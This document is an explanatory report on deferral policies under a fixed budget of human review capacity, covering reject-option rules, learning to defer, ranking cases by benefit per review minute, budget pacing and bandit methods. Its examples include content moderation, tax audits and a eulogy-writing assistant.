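# Deferral policies under a fixed budget of human review capacity

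## What a fixed review budget does to the decision to defer

Deferral means passing a decision from an automated system to a human reviewer. For example, a bank's fraud detector clears or blocks most payments and leaves the rest to an analyst. The rule for choosing which cases to defer is called a deferral policy. Engineers have studied these rules since the 1950s, when they applied them to character-recognition machines. Most of their work assumes that a reviewer is always available at a known cost, but organisations usually have a fixed number of reviewer hours. The review budget is the number of cases that fit into those hours.

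Coverage is the share of decisions that the system makes without human review. The review share is one minus coverage. If a system handles 1,000 decisions and people review 30 of them, coverage is 97% and the review share is 3%. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) defines coverage as the probability that the system's answer is used, and pairs it with selective risk, the average loss on the cases the system keeps. A system can usually lower its selective risk by keeping fewer cases, so each number is hard to interpret without the other.

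Some decisions, such as whether to flag a payment as fraudulent, have a right answer that eventually becomes known. The right answer to a value question depends on what people value or would endorse, and not only on facts. Suppose a woman asks an automated assistant to write a eulogy for her father and mentions in passing that he drank. The assistant has to leave the drinking out, put it in, or ask her. No record shows which is right, because that depends on what she, her mother and perhaps her father would have wanted people to hear at the funeral. Most measurements of deferral come from fields like fraud, where somebody can eventually check the answer, so for cases like the eulogy it is important to know which results depend on being able to check.

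### A fixed price or a fixed number

C. K. Chow published the classic rule in 1970. It assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong answer and a loss of c to abstaining, which means giving no answer and leaving the case to someone else. The expected loss from answering equals the chance of error, so the system should abstain when that chance exceeds c.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through a yes-or-no question with c = 0.2. The system answers yes when the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers no when it is below 0.2, and abstains in between. So at a probability of 0.9 the expected loss from answering is 0.1, and the system answers. At 0.6 the expected loss is 0.4, twice the cost of abstaining, and the system passes the case on. (Once c reaches 0.5 the system has no reason to abstain on a yes-or-no question, because the likelier answer is wrong at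 most half the time.)

Chow's rule sets a fixed penalty for each deferral but doesn't limit the number of deferrals. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) compares this to paying an outside reviewer a fixed fee per post. The platform can buy as many reviews as it likes at that fee.

A review budget instead fixes the number of abstentions and lets the penalty for each one vary. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi, 2019) formalises this problem. The system minimises its errors while abstaining on no more than a fraction δ of cases, with no penalty for abstentions within that limit. The formulation is intended for situations where nobody can set a precise penalty for an abstention and the bottleneck is how fast someone can work through the abstentions. Chow had treated both versions as early as 1957, but most later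 work took up the fixed penalty.

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day, and its reviewers, who never err, can take 300 of them. On an ordinary day, 300 cases have a chance of error above 0.2, so Chow's rule with c = 0.2 sends reviewers exactly as many cases as they can take. The next day, after a news event, 1,500 cases have a chance of error above 0.2. Chow's rule sends all 1,500, but under the budget the cutoff has to rise until only 300 cases lie above it, say to 0.45. A case with a 0.4 chance of error, which would have gone to a reviewer the day before, now goes out unreviewed.

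The value of review time, meaning the loss that one more hour of review would avoid, has changed. Economists call this a shadow price because it determines what is worth doing even though nobody charges it. At 20 reviews an hour, an extra hour would avoid about 4 errors on the ordinary day (20 × 0.2) and about 9 on the busy day.

For a known and steady stream of cases, fixing a review budget instead of a penalty per deferral barely changes the decision to defer. Franc and colleagues prove that fixing the penalty, fixing the coverage, or capping the selective risk all lead to the same kind of rule: the model keeps a case if its expected loss is below a threshold, defers it if the loss is above, and decides ties at random with a suitable probability. Every penalty then corresponds to some number of deferrals, so the designer can choose either one first.

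A fixed budget is harder to apply when the stream of cases is unknown or keeps changing. With a fixed price per deferral, the designer knows the threshold in advance, because it is the price. Shekhar and colleagues point out that with a fixed number of deferrals, the designer has to estimate the threshold from data. Finding how many cases lie above a given score only requires counting them, not knowing the correct answers, so this step works for value questions too. The score itself is harder to carry over. For the eulogy, "chance of error" means something like the chance that the family would object on reflection, and few systems have ever had records against which to check such a number.

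The penalty for abstaining is also hard to state when errors and abstentions are measured in different units, as Franc and colleagues note. A badly judged eulogy causes a family some pain, while a review takes a stranger four minutes, and few people could say with confidence how many minutes the pain is worth. A fixed budget lets the designer count reviewer hours instead of answering that question directly, but whoever sets the number of reviewers still chooses an exchange rate between errors and review time, usually without writing it down.

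### Abstaining, and deferring to somebody in particular

So far, this report has treated review only as a use of limited capacity. In selective prediction, also called classification with a reject option, the system decides whether to abstain based only on how likely its own answer is to be wrong. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys this work and identifies two grounds for abstaining. The first is ambiguity, where the system cannot recover the right answer in some region of cases, for example because near-identical cases there have different answers. The second is novelty, where a case looks unlike anything in the training data.

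*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced learning to defer, in which the system compares its own expected loss with that of a particular reviewer. In selective prediction, the total loss is the system's loss on the cases it keeps plus a constant penalty for each case it passes on. Learning to defer replaces that constant with the reviewer's loss on the case. Selective prediction is therefore the special case in which the reviewer's loss is the same on every case.

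Real reviewers are better at some cases than others. Madras and colleagues imagine a program that screens for melanoma and is poor at recognising the non-pigmented kind. Selective prediction would pass those cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the program should answer despite its low confidence and leave the doctor's time for illnesses the doctor knows well.

This matters more for value questions than for melanoma, I would have thought obviously so were it not that the literature hardly discusses it.

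A reviewer at the company that runs the assistant reads the same message from the grieving daughter and may know no better than the assistant what her family would want. If so, deferring takes four minutes of the reviewer's time without improving the response, however low the assistant's confidence was.

Learning to defer does not by itself keep deferrals within a budget. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) observe that if one expert consistently outperforms the model and all the other experts, the optimal assignment without capacity limits sends that expert every case. Some methods add a constant penalty per deferral to reduce the number of deferrals. Alves and colleagues argue that this fails when experts work different schedules and take days off, because the right penalty depends on how many experts are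 available that day.

They also warn against the popular practice of training the system and the deferral rule together and letting the system perform poorly on the cases that people will take. This makes sense only while enough reviewers are available. When reviewers are short, the system has to handle those cases without having been trained to do so.

### How large the gap can be

Facebook had 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers from April to June 2023, according to company figures cited by Lykouris and Weng. If each reviewer checked one post a minute for 160 hours a month, each would review 9,600 posts. Together they would review 144 million posts a month, a review share of 0.24%.

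The pace of 60 an hour is an assumption, and a generous one for cases that need thought. At ten minutes a case, which is not long for a dispute about satire or a eulogy, the share falls to about one in 4,170.

These figures are more than three years old, and the review share has probably fallen since. In March 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook, announced that it would rely less on human moderators and more on AI, though Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators* notes that the company did not say how much of its contract workforce it would cut. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, drawing on the Financial Times, reports that language models have already taken over roughly half of human moderation requests. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes a Guardian report in which an employee describes "skeleton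 teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Meta responds that its new systems make 13% fewer errors than people. These reports don't provide a new headcount, but if the number of reviewers had halved while the number of posts stayed the same, reviewers would see about one post in 833.

One in 417 is not alarming in itself, because most posts are things like holiday photographs and birthday wishes, which don't need a moderator's attention. The important comparison is between 144 million and the number of posts that deserve a second look.

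### Hours, timing and attention

"Reviewers are scarce" can mean that there are too few reviewer hours in total, that too few are available when a case needs them, or that the reviewer on duty has too little attention left. People often treat these as one problem, but fixing one may not help with the others.

The Facebook arithmetic concerns total hours, 2.4 million of them a month. More reviewers, or quicker reviews, would raise that total.

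Lykouris and Weng give an example in which total review capacity is ample but comes too late to be useful. In a version with round numbers, posts arrive steadily through the first 11 hours of a day, and people stop looking at each one after two hours. The reviewers start work after hour 13 and have enough capacity to review all the day's posts by midnight, but by then nobody is looking at any of them. Moving these reviewers to the morning would help a great deal, while hiring more for the late shift would change nothing. Capacity at a given moment also depends on which cases are already waiting. For this reason, *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) treats the cost of deferral as "state dependent rather than fixed", because each case sent to a busy reviewer also delays others.

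Reviewers' attention is harder to measure than their hours or the number of cases they handle. Counting capacity as 9,600 posts a month gives the last post of a shift the same weight as the first, although a tired reviewer may approve whatever is on the screen. Researchers have begun to drop the assumption that reviewers don't change, as in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026), but most models still count only hours or cases. An organisation can therefore stay within its budget on every measure it records while the quality of its reviews falls.

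### Why "defer whenever unsure" is not a policy

Many designers would say they intend the system to handle the cases it is sure of and people to handle the rest. This rule works well enough when the system is unsure about only a few cases. But suppose Facebook's software were unsure about 1% of posts. That would be 600 million posts a month against 144 million reviews, so fewer than one in four would reach a person. The rule offers no way to choose among them, so the real policy would be one that nobody designed, perhaps the order of arrival or whichever list a moderator opens first. If the posts wait their turn instead, the backlog grows by 456 million a month, which is more than three months' work for the entire staff.

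One option is to hire more reviewers. At the same pace, 600 million reviews would take 62,500 reviewers, more than four times the 2023 figure. Another is to wait for better models, which do reduce the number of uncertain cases in many fields. But Hendrickx and colleagues explain that more training data does not remove ambiguity when cases with the same features have different answers. Value questions on which decent people disagree look much like this, so there is some reason to expect uncertain cases to persist longest there.

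A designer could keep the slogan by defining "unsure" more strictly, until only 144 million cases qualify, but the budget would then be setting the threshold. The threshold would have to change whenever the posts or the reviewers did, and it would sometimes have to be lowered. Lykouris and Weng note that a static threshold sometimes yields too few borderline posts, so reviewers miss errors among the less doubtful posts that they had time to catch. The cases with the highest chance of error also might not be the best use of a reviewer, since the reviewer may do no better on them.

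The slogan also leaves out the cases that nobody reviews. *READY or Not* (2026) makes a related criticism of deferral rates, which on their own don't show what happens to the deferred cases. Under a budget, many of them get the default action, which is whatever the system does when no person reviews a case. The choice of default can matter as much as the choice of cases. If the assistant's default is to ask the daughter whether to mention the drinking, a missed review means she gets one more message, but if the default is to leave the drinking out, she may never notice that there was a choice.

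## Choosing which cases to review when the number is fixed

When a system is unsure about more cases than people can review, the designer needs a way to rank them. The natural measure is how much loss a review would avoid. Suppose the system gets a case wrong with probability p, a reviewer gets it wrong with probability q, and a mistake costs s, the stake. The expected loss is s × p if the system decides and s × q if the reviewer decides. The benefit of review is the difference:

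benefit of review = s × (p − q)

If a bank's system is wrong about 10% of a certain kind of payment and its analysts are wrong about 4%, reviewing a £500 payment of that kind avoids an expected loss of £30. (Blocking an honest payment may cost less than letting a fraud through. In that case the two expected losses take the place of s × p and s × q, and the rest of the argument stays the same.)

Confidence rules leave out the reviewer's error rate, q. When q exceeds p, as with the doctor in the melanoma example, the benefit of review is negative, and people should not take the case even if they have time to spare. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) notes that this can happen in practice. For the eulogy, where the reviewer may know no better than the assistant, p − q is near zero however high the stake.

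If all reviews take equally long, reviewers should take the cases with the largest benefit, and stop when the budget runs out or no remaining case has a positive benefit. If some reviews take longer than others, cases should be ranked by benefit per minute. Suppose a reviewer could spend an hour on either one case with a benefit of 4 units or six ten-minute cases with a benefit of 0.8 units each. The six short cases have a total benefit of 4.8 units, so reviewing them is the better use of the hour, and ranking by benefit per minute puts them first.

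### An example with three classes of case

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a week, which fall into three classes, and its reviewers have 3,600 minutes.

| Class | Cases | System error | Reviewer error | Stake | Minutes per review | Benefit per case | Benefit per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 30% | 25% | 1 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| B | 300 | 10% | 2% | 10 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.080 |
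| C | 100 | 5% | 1% | 100 | 60 | 4 | 0.067 |

With no review, the expected loss is 980 units. Reviewing every case would avoid 670 of those units but take 12,000 minutes, and the budget covers 30% of that time.

Ranking by benefit per minute puts class B first. Reviewing its 300 cases takes 3,000 minutes and avoids 240 units. Reviewing ten class C cases in the remaining 600 minutes avoids another 40, for a total of 280.

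Ranking by benefit per case puts class C first, because each C review avoids 4 units. But each one takes an hour, so the reviewers can complete only 60 and avoid 240 units in total.

Sending the least certain cases first does far worse. The system is least certain about class A, so reviewers spend 3,000 minutes on those cases but avoid only 30 units, because they make nearly as many mistakes as the system does. They spend the remaining 600 minutes reviewing 60 B cases, which avoids another 48 units and brings the total to 78. Choosing cases at random would avoid about 200.

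These numbers are the worst case for the confidence rule, because the system is least sure where mistakes matter least and people help least. *Online Decision Deferral under Budget Constraints* (Reid, Sühr and colleagues, 2024) simulated both favourable and unfavourable conditions for this kind of rule. It compared a method that estimates the skill of both the system and the reviewer with the best possible cutoff based only on the system's expected performance. When the simulated reviewer was strong where the system was weak, the method had no significant advantage, because the system's expected performance already indicated how well the reviewer would do. When the two skills were unrelated, the cutoff carried no information about the reviewer, and it also could not favour cases that were quicker to review. A designer who wants to keep a simple confidence rule should therefore check whether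 people really are better at the cases the system finds hard.

Ranking by benefit per minute gives the exact optimum here because ten C cases exactly fill the last 600 minutes. With 3,630 minutes, the best plan drops three B cases to make room for an eleventh C case. Finding the exact optimum is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one chooses items to pack into a bag of limited size. As Reid and colleagues note, it is computationally hard even when the designer knows every case's benefit and review time in advance. This rarely matters in practice, because working down the list loses less than the benefit of the first case that doesn't fit, which is small compared with the total benefit when the budget covers hundreds of cases.

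### The price of review time

The same rule follows from a standard piece of mathematics, which also gives the value of an extra hour. The designer wants the set of cases with the largest total benefit whose reviews take no more than M minutes. Instead of enforcing the limit directly, suppose the designer charges a price λ for every minute of review. This price is called a Lagrange multiplier. Each reviewed case then contributes

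benefit − λ × minutes

and the designer can decide each case without looking at the others. A case deserves review if its benefit per minute exceeds λ. The right price is the lowest one at which the chosen reviews fit into the budget. *Budget-Constrained Causal Bandits* (2026) derives the same rule for advertising, where a company should target a customer if the extra benefit per dollar exceeds the price that its budget implies.

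In the example, λ is 0.067 units per minute, or 4 units an hour. If λ were any lower, all the C cases would qualify along with the B cases, and together they would need 9,000 minutes, more than the budget allows. At this value, the benefit of reviewing a C case exactly equals λ times the minutes it takes, so the reviewers take as many C cases as fit. One more hour would let them review one more C case and avoid 4 more units.

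An extra hour of review avoids less loss as the budget grows. If the reviewers had fewer than 3,000 minutes, an extra hour would go to class B and avoid 4.8 units. Between 3,000 and 9,000 minutes, it avoids 4. Beyond 9,000 minutes, only class A is left, and an extra hour avoids 0.6. A manager who thinks an hour of staff time is worth 1 unit should therefore pay for 9,000 minutes and leave every A case to the system.

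The designer needs only the ratios between stakes to choose cases. Multiplying every stake by ten would multiply the threshold for review by ten and leave the choice of cases unchanged. This makes the rule somewhat easier to apply to value questions. Most people would agree that a badly judged eulogy is worse than a clumsy birthday message, even if they couldn't put a number on either. The absolute numbers matter when someone has to decide how many reviewers to hire.

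Organisations sometimes also set a minimum number of reviews, perhaps because a regulator or a manager counts them. *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints* (2026) handles such a minimum together with a budget. Each case's score becomes its benefit minus λ times its review time, plus a fixed bonus for counting toward the minimum. The bonus is the same for a five-minute case as for an hour-long one, so it favours quick cases. In the three-class example, a minimum of 400 reviews would make the reviewers replace eight of their ten C cases, mostly with A cases, and the loss avoided would drop from 280 units to about 251.

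A designer can also set a limit on the number of errors and minimize cost within it. *Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models* (2026) does this for language models that pass cases to one another. The multiplier is then a weight on each error instead of on each minute. The paper shows that every efficient combination of error and cost is optimal for some value of this weight, so both starting points lead to the same family of rules.

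### Training a model for the cases it keeps

Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, proved which policy is best when reviews are of equal length, the model is fixed, and the share of cases reviewed is capped at b. The policy sends a case to a person when the model's expected loss exceeds the person's by more than a threshold. This threshold equals the reduction in expected loss that one more review would bring. It is never negative, so the policy leaves reviewers idle rather than giving them cases they would handle worse than the model.

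The person's expected loss has to be an average over the reviewers who might receive the case. Okati and colleagues prove that using the loss of the reviewers' average answer instead gives too low a figure whenever reviewers disagree. Suppose the right answer is 50, and half the reviewers say 40 while the other half say 60. Their average is exactly right, but whichever reviewer gets the case will be off by 10. Reviewers disagree a great deal about value questions, so a designer who tests a panel's average verdict will overestimate how well a single reviewer can do.

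They also show that a model trained to handle every case can be the wrong model once people take some of them. Training on all the cases is a compromise. It stops when any small change that helps on some cases would do equal harm on others. If people then take the cases on one side of that compromise, the model can improve on the rest by ignoring them. In technical terms, the gradient of the average loss, which gives the direction of improvement, is zero over all the cases together. If it isn't zero over the deferred cases alone, it can't be zero over the remaining ones either, so a better model for those exists. (A model flexible enough to give its best answer to each case separately would not have to compromise, so the gain should shrink as models become more capable.)

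Okati and colleagues use a training procedure that alternates between choosing cases and improving the model. It first trains the model on every case. It then compares the model's loss on each case with the loss of the people who labelled it, and sets aside the cases where the model does worse by the widest margin, up to the share b. It continues training the model on the remaining cases, then repeats the comparison with the improved model. The researchers prove that the total loss falls with each round if the training steps are small enough, although the procedure can settle on a local minimum rather than the best solution overall.

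This comparison requires the right answer and the person's answer, and neither is available when a new case arrives. The last step is therefore to train a second model to predict, from the case alone, whether the rule would have sent it to a person. In deployment, the quality of the triage depends on this second model.

A small artificial problem with 72 data points illustrates the theory. The true curve switched between a gentle and a steep S-shape, but the model could fit only a single S-shape. Simulated people gave the right answer plus random noise, which varied in size along the curve. Trained on all the data and used alone, the model had an average squared error of 0.0053. Adding the best triage policy for that model reduced the error to 0.0020, and training the model for triage reduced it further, to 0.0009. Judging by the simulated noise levels, the people alone would have averaged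 about 0.0038, so the combination did better than either the people or the model.

The experiment also paired the triage-trained model with the triage policy meant for the ordinary model. The error rose to 0.0031, higher than the ordinary model's error with its own policy. This result quantifies the risk that Alves and colleagues warned about, of training a system to neglect the cases that people will take. It is less informative about tight budgets, because the training set no limit on how many cases people could take. If people can review only one case in 417, removing those cases from the training data will usually change the model very little.

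The tests on real data are now mostly of historical interest because they used neural network designs from 2014 and 2015. In one dataset, three to five crowd workers labelled each of 24,783 tweets as hate speech, offensive or neither. In the other, at least 30 people sorted each of 10,000 galaxy images into one of two types. For most shares of cases sent to review, the new method made fewer errors than four alternatives, including sending the least confident cases first. People were more accurate than the model on almost all the tweets, so the policy sent people nearly as many as the cap allowed. The model was better on some of the galaxy images, so the policy left some to the model even when the cap allowed people to label everything.

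Judging whether a tweet is offensive is closer to a value question than detecting fraud is, since the answer depends on how people judge the tweet. But the experiment took the most common label as the truth and then drew the "reviewer's" answer from the same labels. When two of three workers agree, a label drawn this way is correct two times in three by construction. The test measures how well reviewers match the majority of a small panel, which may differ from what the people affected would endorse on reflection.

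### Spending a budget as cases arrive

The three-class example assumed that the designer could see the whole week's cases before choosing. Usually the system has to decide whether to send a case for review before later cases arrive. It could compare each case's expected benefit per minute of review with a threshold, but the right threshold depends on the cases that haven't arrived yet.

Balseiro, Lu and Mirrokni (2020), in *The Best of Many Worlds*, study a simple solution, mainly with advertising budgets and airline seats in mind. The system starts with a guess at the price and adjusts it after every case. In the example, 3,600 minutes for 1,000 cases comes to 3.6 minutes per case. One version of the adjustment is

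new price = old price + η × (minutes just spent − 3.6)

where η is a small step size and the price never goes below zero. With η = 0.0001, an hour-long review raises the price by 0.00564, a ten-minute review raises it by 0.00064, and a case that nobody reviews lowers it by 0.00036.

Suppose the threshold starts at 0.05. Both B and C cases exceed it, and reviewing all of them would take an average of 9 minutes per arriving case, well over the 3.6 available, so the threshold rises. Once it passes 0.067, only B cases qualify, review time drops to 3 minutes per arriving case, and the threshold falls again. It ends up staying around 0.067 and sends roughly one C case in ten to review, the same share the designer would have chosen knowing the whole week's cases in advance.

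The usual measure of such methods is regret, the gap between the benefit a method collects and the most anyone could have collected by knowing all the cases in advance. Balseiro and colleagues prove that if the cases are independent draws from an unchanging mix, regret grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of cases. With four times as many cases and four times the budget, the bound on regret roughly doubles, so the bound per case roughly halves. No method can guarantee a better rate without further assumptions. They also prove that the budget never runs out long before the end of the period, whatever the order of the cases.

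The guarantees weaken a lot when the mix changes. If cases arrive in the worst possible order, the method is guaranteed only a fraction of the best result, equal to the average budget per case divided by the length of the longest review. In the example, this is 3.6/60, or 6%. With reviews of equal length and enough capacity to review one case in 417, it is 1/417, which is almost no guarantee. Cases rarely arrive in an order that bad, but a single change halfway through the period can make regret grow in proportion to the number of cases, whatever the method, because nobody can tell before the change whether to save reviews for later.

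Regular patterns do much less damage. Balseiro and colleagues show that regret still grows more slowly than the number of cases when the mix repeats in daily or weekly cycles, as long as the cycles are short compared with the whole period. *Robust Budget Pacing with a Single Sample* (2023) describes a later version of the method that can follow any planned schedule for using the budget, so a moderation team could schedule more reviews on Saturday nights. It also reports that other methods keep regret below a constant, however many cases arrive, if they have one past sample from each period's mix. Last week's records might provide those samples if this week is similar.

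Unlike an advertiser's unspent money, a reviewer's idle time can't be saved, which these results don't account for. A deferral threshold that holds back review time for later works only if the cases can wait or the reviewers can move their hours. Otherwise each shift needs its own budget and threshold.

### When the benefits are unknown as well

Balseiro and colleagues assume that the system sees the benefit and resource use of each case when it arrives. Related work on "bandits with knapsacks" drops this assumption. A bandit problem resembles a gambler's choice between slot machines with unknown payouts. In *Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013), a learner repeatedly picks one of m actions and finds out only afterwards what it gained and what resources it used. The process stops when any resource runs out. One of the paper's methods keeps an updated weight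 for each resource and picks the action with the highest ratio of gain to weighted resource use, using optimistic estimates so that it keeps trying actions it knows little about.

They prove that regret is at most about

√(m × OPT) + OPT × √(m / B)

where OPT is the best achievable total and B is the smallest budget. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the second term with two actions and a budget of 200 reviews is 10% of the best total. With 20,000 reviews it is 1%. So the guarantee depends on the absolute number of reviews, and a large platform can learn a good policy from a small review share more easily than a small firm can.

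This basic model treats all cases as alike and assumes that nothing changes over time. Reid and colleagues use a version in which each case has d measured features that help predict how well the system and the reviewer will do. With these features, their guarantee requires a budget of more than √d × T^(3/4) for T cases. If each case has 20 features and each review uses one unit of budget, a million cases would require about 141,000 reviews, or 14% of cases. Facebook's 60 billion posts a month would require about 540 million reviews, against a capacity of 144 million.

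These figures are only orders of magnitude because the formula omits constants, and the method can work with a smaller budget than the formula gives. In one simulation with 50,000 cases, it approached the best fixed policy with a budget of 8,000 units, where the formula gives about 15,000. Still, the theory doesn't guarantee good results when people can review well under 1% of cases.

Bandit models also don't fit every deferral problem. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) considers an organisation that pays experts for answers while still training its deferral rule. Each answer costs money now and has value for later cases, and the paper argues that a single reward per choice cannot express both.

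### Testing the assumptions

Ranking cases by benefit per minute assumes that the designer knows the error rates, stakes and review times, but small mistakes in these do little harm. Suppose reviewers get 4% of class B cases wrong, when the designer assumed 2%. Over 300 cases that is 12 mistakes instead of 6, a difference a manager could easily miss. Benefit per minute in class B drops from 0.08 to 0.06, so reviewing class C first would have avoided 240 units, compared with 220 under the original plan. The loss is small because a small mistake can only reorder cases whose benefits per minute were nearly equal.

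The designer is more likely to misjudge the stakes badly than the error rates. Class C takes priority over class B once class C's stake exceeds 120. If the designer estimated that stake at 100 and it was really 200, the plan would avoid 320 units when it could have avoided 480. On value questions, reasonable people could easily differ by a factor of two about how bad a mistake is, so estimating the stake may deserve more care than estimating the system's error rate. Estimating error rates is a separate problem when mistakes are found only in reviewed cases.

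Review times can also be hard to predict. Reid and colleagues tested their method on recorded answers from 145 people who had classified blurred images, counting the time each answer took against the budget. Many answers took far longer than the typical one, and the method could not predict which ones. With the weaker of two image models, it did markedly worse at the tightest budget, because the people were often better than that model and the best strategy was to fit in as many of their answers as possible.

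Adding up losses across cases assumes that a wrong decision counts the same no matter how many the person has already received. The best plan in the three-class example sends no A cases to a human reviewer, although the system gets 30% of them wrong. This may be acceptable if each A case is a minor complaint from a different person. But if the same people land in class A every week, the fifth wrong decision may hurt someone more than the first did. A designer could raise the stakes for people the system has already failed, but then today's decisions change tomorrow's stakes, and ranking today's cases is no longer enough to choose which to review. Irreversible losses raise another problem for simple sums.

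The rule also ranks cases one by one, which assumes that the benefit of reviewing one case doesn't depend on which others are reviewed. Suppose all 100 C cases are the same dispute, so that one ruling settles them all. The first hour of review then avoids 400 units instead of 4, and spending another 99 hours on the remaining C cases avoids nothing more.

Cases also affect each other by competing for the same reviewers. Saketos and colleagues prove that in their model of a review queue, the system should defer a case when the expected loss from its own answer exceeds the added loss that one more deferral would cause. That added loss depends on how much time is left in the period and how many cases are already waiting. The system might therefore defer a case at nine in the morning, when the queue is empty, but answer the same case itself at noon, when forty others are waiting.

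## What reviewing one case in a thousand can achieve

When reviewers can see only one case in a thousand, the budget sets coverage at 99.9%. The remaining choices are which cases to send to reviewers and how many reviews to use on randomly drawn cases, as a check on the rest.

The value of reviewing one case in a thousand can vary by a factor of a hundred or more, depending on how unevenly the avoidable loss is spread across cases. Unless a source is named, the calculations below are the author's own illustrations, not measurements. They assume that a system makes a million decisions a month, that reviewers can check 1,000 of them, and that every review takes the same amount of time.

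### How concentrated the avoidable loss is

If every case had the same benefit of review, 1,000 reviews would avoid 0.1% of the loss that reviewing everything would avoid, and it wouldn't matter which cases people saw. In many fields a few cases account for much of the loss. A common model for this is the Pareto law, in which the share of cases with a benefit above x falls in proportion to 1/x^a. The smaller the exponent a, the more the largest cases dominate. For any a above 1, the top share p of cases carries this share of the total:

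share of total = p^(1 − 1/a)

The formula comes from comparing the average benefit of the top cases with the average over all cases. The cutoff for the top share p is p^(−1/a) times the smallest benefit, and the cases above any cutoff average a/(a − 1) times that cutoff. The average over all cases is a/(a − 1) times the smallest benefit, so the top cases average p^(−1/a) times the overall average. Multiplying this ratio by p, the share of cases, gives the top cases' share of the total benefit, p^(1 − 1/a).

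| Exponent a | Share of loss in the top 0.1% | Share in the top 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.16 | 39% | 42% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 12.6% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 1% | 1.6% |
| All cases equal | 0.1% | 0.2% |

An exponent of 1.16 corresponds to the familiar rule that 20% of cases account for 80% of the total. With an exponent of a = 1.5, the first thousand reviews prevent a hundred times as much loss as they would if all cases were equal, but 90% of the avoidable loss still falls in cases that nobody reviews. A second thousand reviews would prevent only another 2.6% of the total.

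These figures assume that reviewers get the cases with the largest benefit. Tax audits show how much the result depends on how cases are ranked. From 2010 to 2014, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited an average of 0.644% of individual returns. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) tested ways of choosing that share, using about 71,900 returns that the IRS had audited at random. When models ranked returns by the chance that a taxpayer had understated the tax by more than $200, the audits found about $3.6 billion. When models ranked them by the expected size of the understatement, the same number of audits found about $10 billion.

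The better ranking also produced more audits that changed nothing, up to 20–23% of them. The overturn rate is the share of reviews that change the original decision. A manager who used it to compare the two rankings would have chosen the one whose audits found about a third as much money.

The order reversed when Black and colleagues fixed the total cost of the audits at $125 million instead of their number. Audits of the highest earners cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits, so ranking by expected amount used up the money quickly and yielded $2.2 billion, against $3.7 billion for ranking by chance of error. Ranking by expected amount per dollar of audit cost, the counterpart of benefit per minute, yielded $21.1 billion. But almost all of those audits fell on people with low incomes, whom the IRS can audit by letter. The IRS treats an unanswered letter as an admission, so some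 of that revenue may be money people didn't owe but were charged because they never replied. A designer could not detect either problem from the ranking rule alone.

### What a noisy score picks out

A designer never sees the true benefit of reviewing a case, only a score that correlates with it. Suppose the score and the benefit are jointly normal, meaning roughly that both follow bell curves and rise together along a straight line, with correlation r. A formula in Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, then gives the average benefit of the cases with the highest scores. For the top 0.1%, it is

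average benefit of all cases + r × 3.37 standard deviations

where 3.37 is how far the top thousandth of a bell curve lies above its centre on average. If the average benefit is 1 unit and the standard deviation is also 1 unit, a score with r = 0.5 picks cases worth 2.7 units each. Random choice would give 1 unit, and a perfect score 4.4. Even a perfect score would avoid only 0.44% of the total, because a bell curve has so few extreme cases to find.

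Losses are often more lopsided than a bell curve, so the last column below assumes that the logarithm of the benefit follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. A case one standard deviation above the typical case then has about seven times the benefit. In that column, r is the correlation between the score and the logarithm of the benefit.

| Correlation r | Loss avoided, bell-curve benefits | Loss avoided, lopsided benefits |
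|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 0.5 | 0.27% | 1.8% |
| 0.6 | 0.30% | 2.9% |
| 1 (perfect score) | 0.44% | 13.8% |

When the benefits of review are concentrated in a few cases, selecting cases by a score with r = 0.5 yields eighteen times the benefit of random selection, but less than half the benefit of a perfect score. The shares in the Pareto table are therefore upper limits, and an ordinary score may achieve far less.

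The quality of a score can depend on details that a designer might not consider part of the deferral policy. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. The study compared eight set-ups, which differed in details such as whether the prompt included examples or asked for reasoning first. Their accuracy against human coders was nearly identical, at 68.2% to 70.3%. For all eight, Yorke then flagged an answer for human review if the model's probability for a topic code, read at a chosen point in its output, was below 0.99. The share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0% across the set-ups.

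In the default set-up, the rule flagged 36.0% of answers, and accuracy among the rest was 83.6%, compared with 69.6% overall. Those figures imply that the flagged answers included about two-thirds of the disagreements with the human coders. When the prompt asked the model to reason step by step, the rule flagged only 0.9% of answers, which could have included at most 3% of the disagreements. Yorke warns that in this version the number may come from a point before the model reached its answer, so it may not measure confidence in that answer. No one actually reviewed the flagged answers.

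A fixed budget would have prevented the swings in workload, since the designer would send reviewers the 1,000 lowest-scoring cases whatever their scores. But it would not have made the score better at separating right answers from wrong ones. If nearly every answer scores close to 1, right or wrong, reviewers would still receive a full day's work, but the cases would be selected by tiny differences in score that may mean nothing.

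### The optimizer's curse

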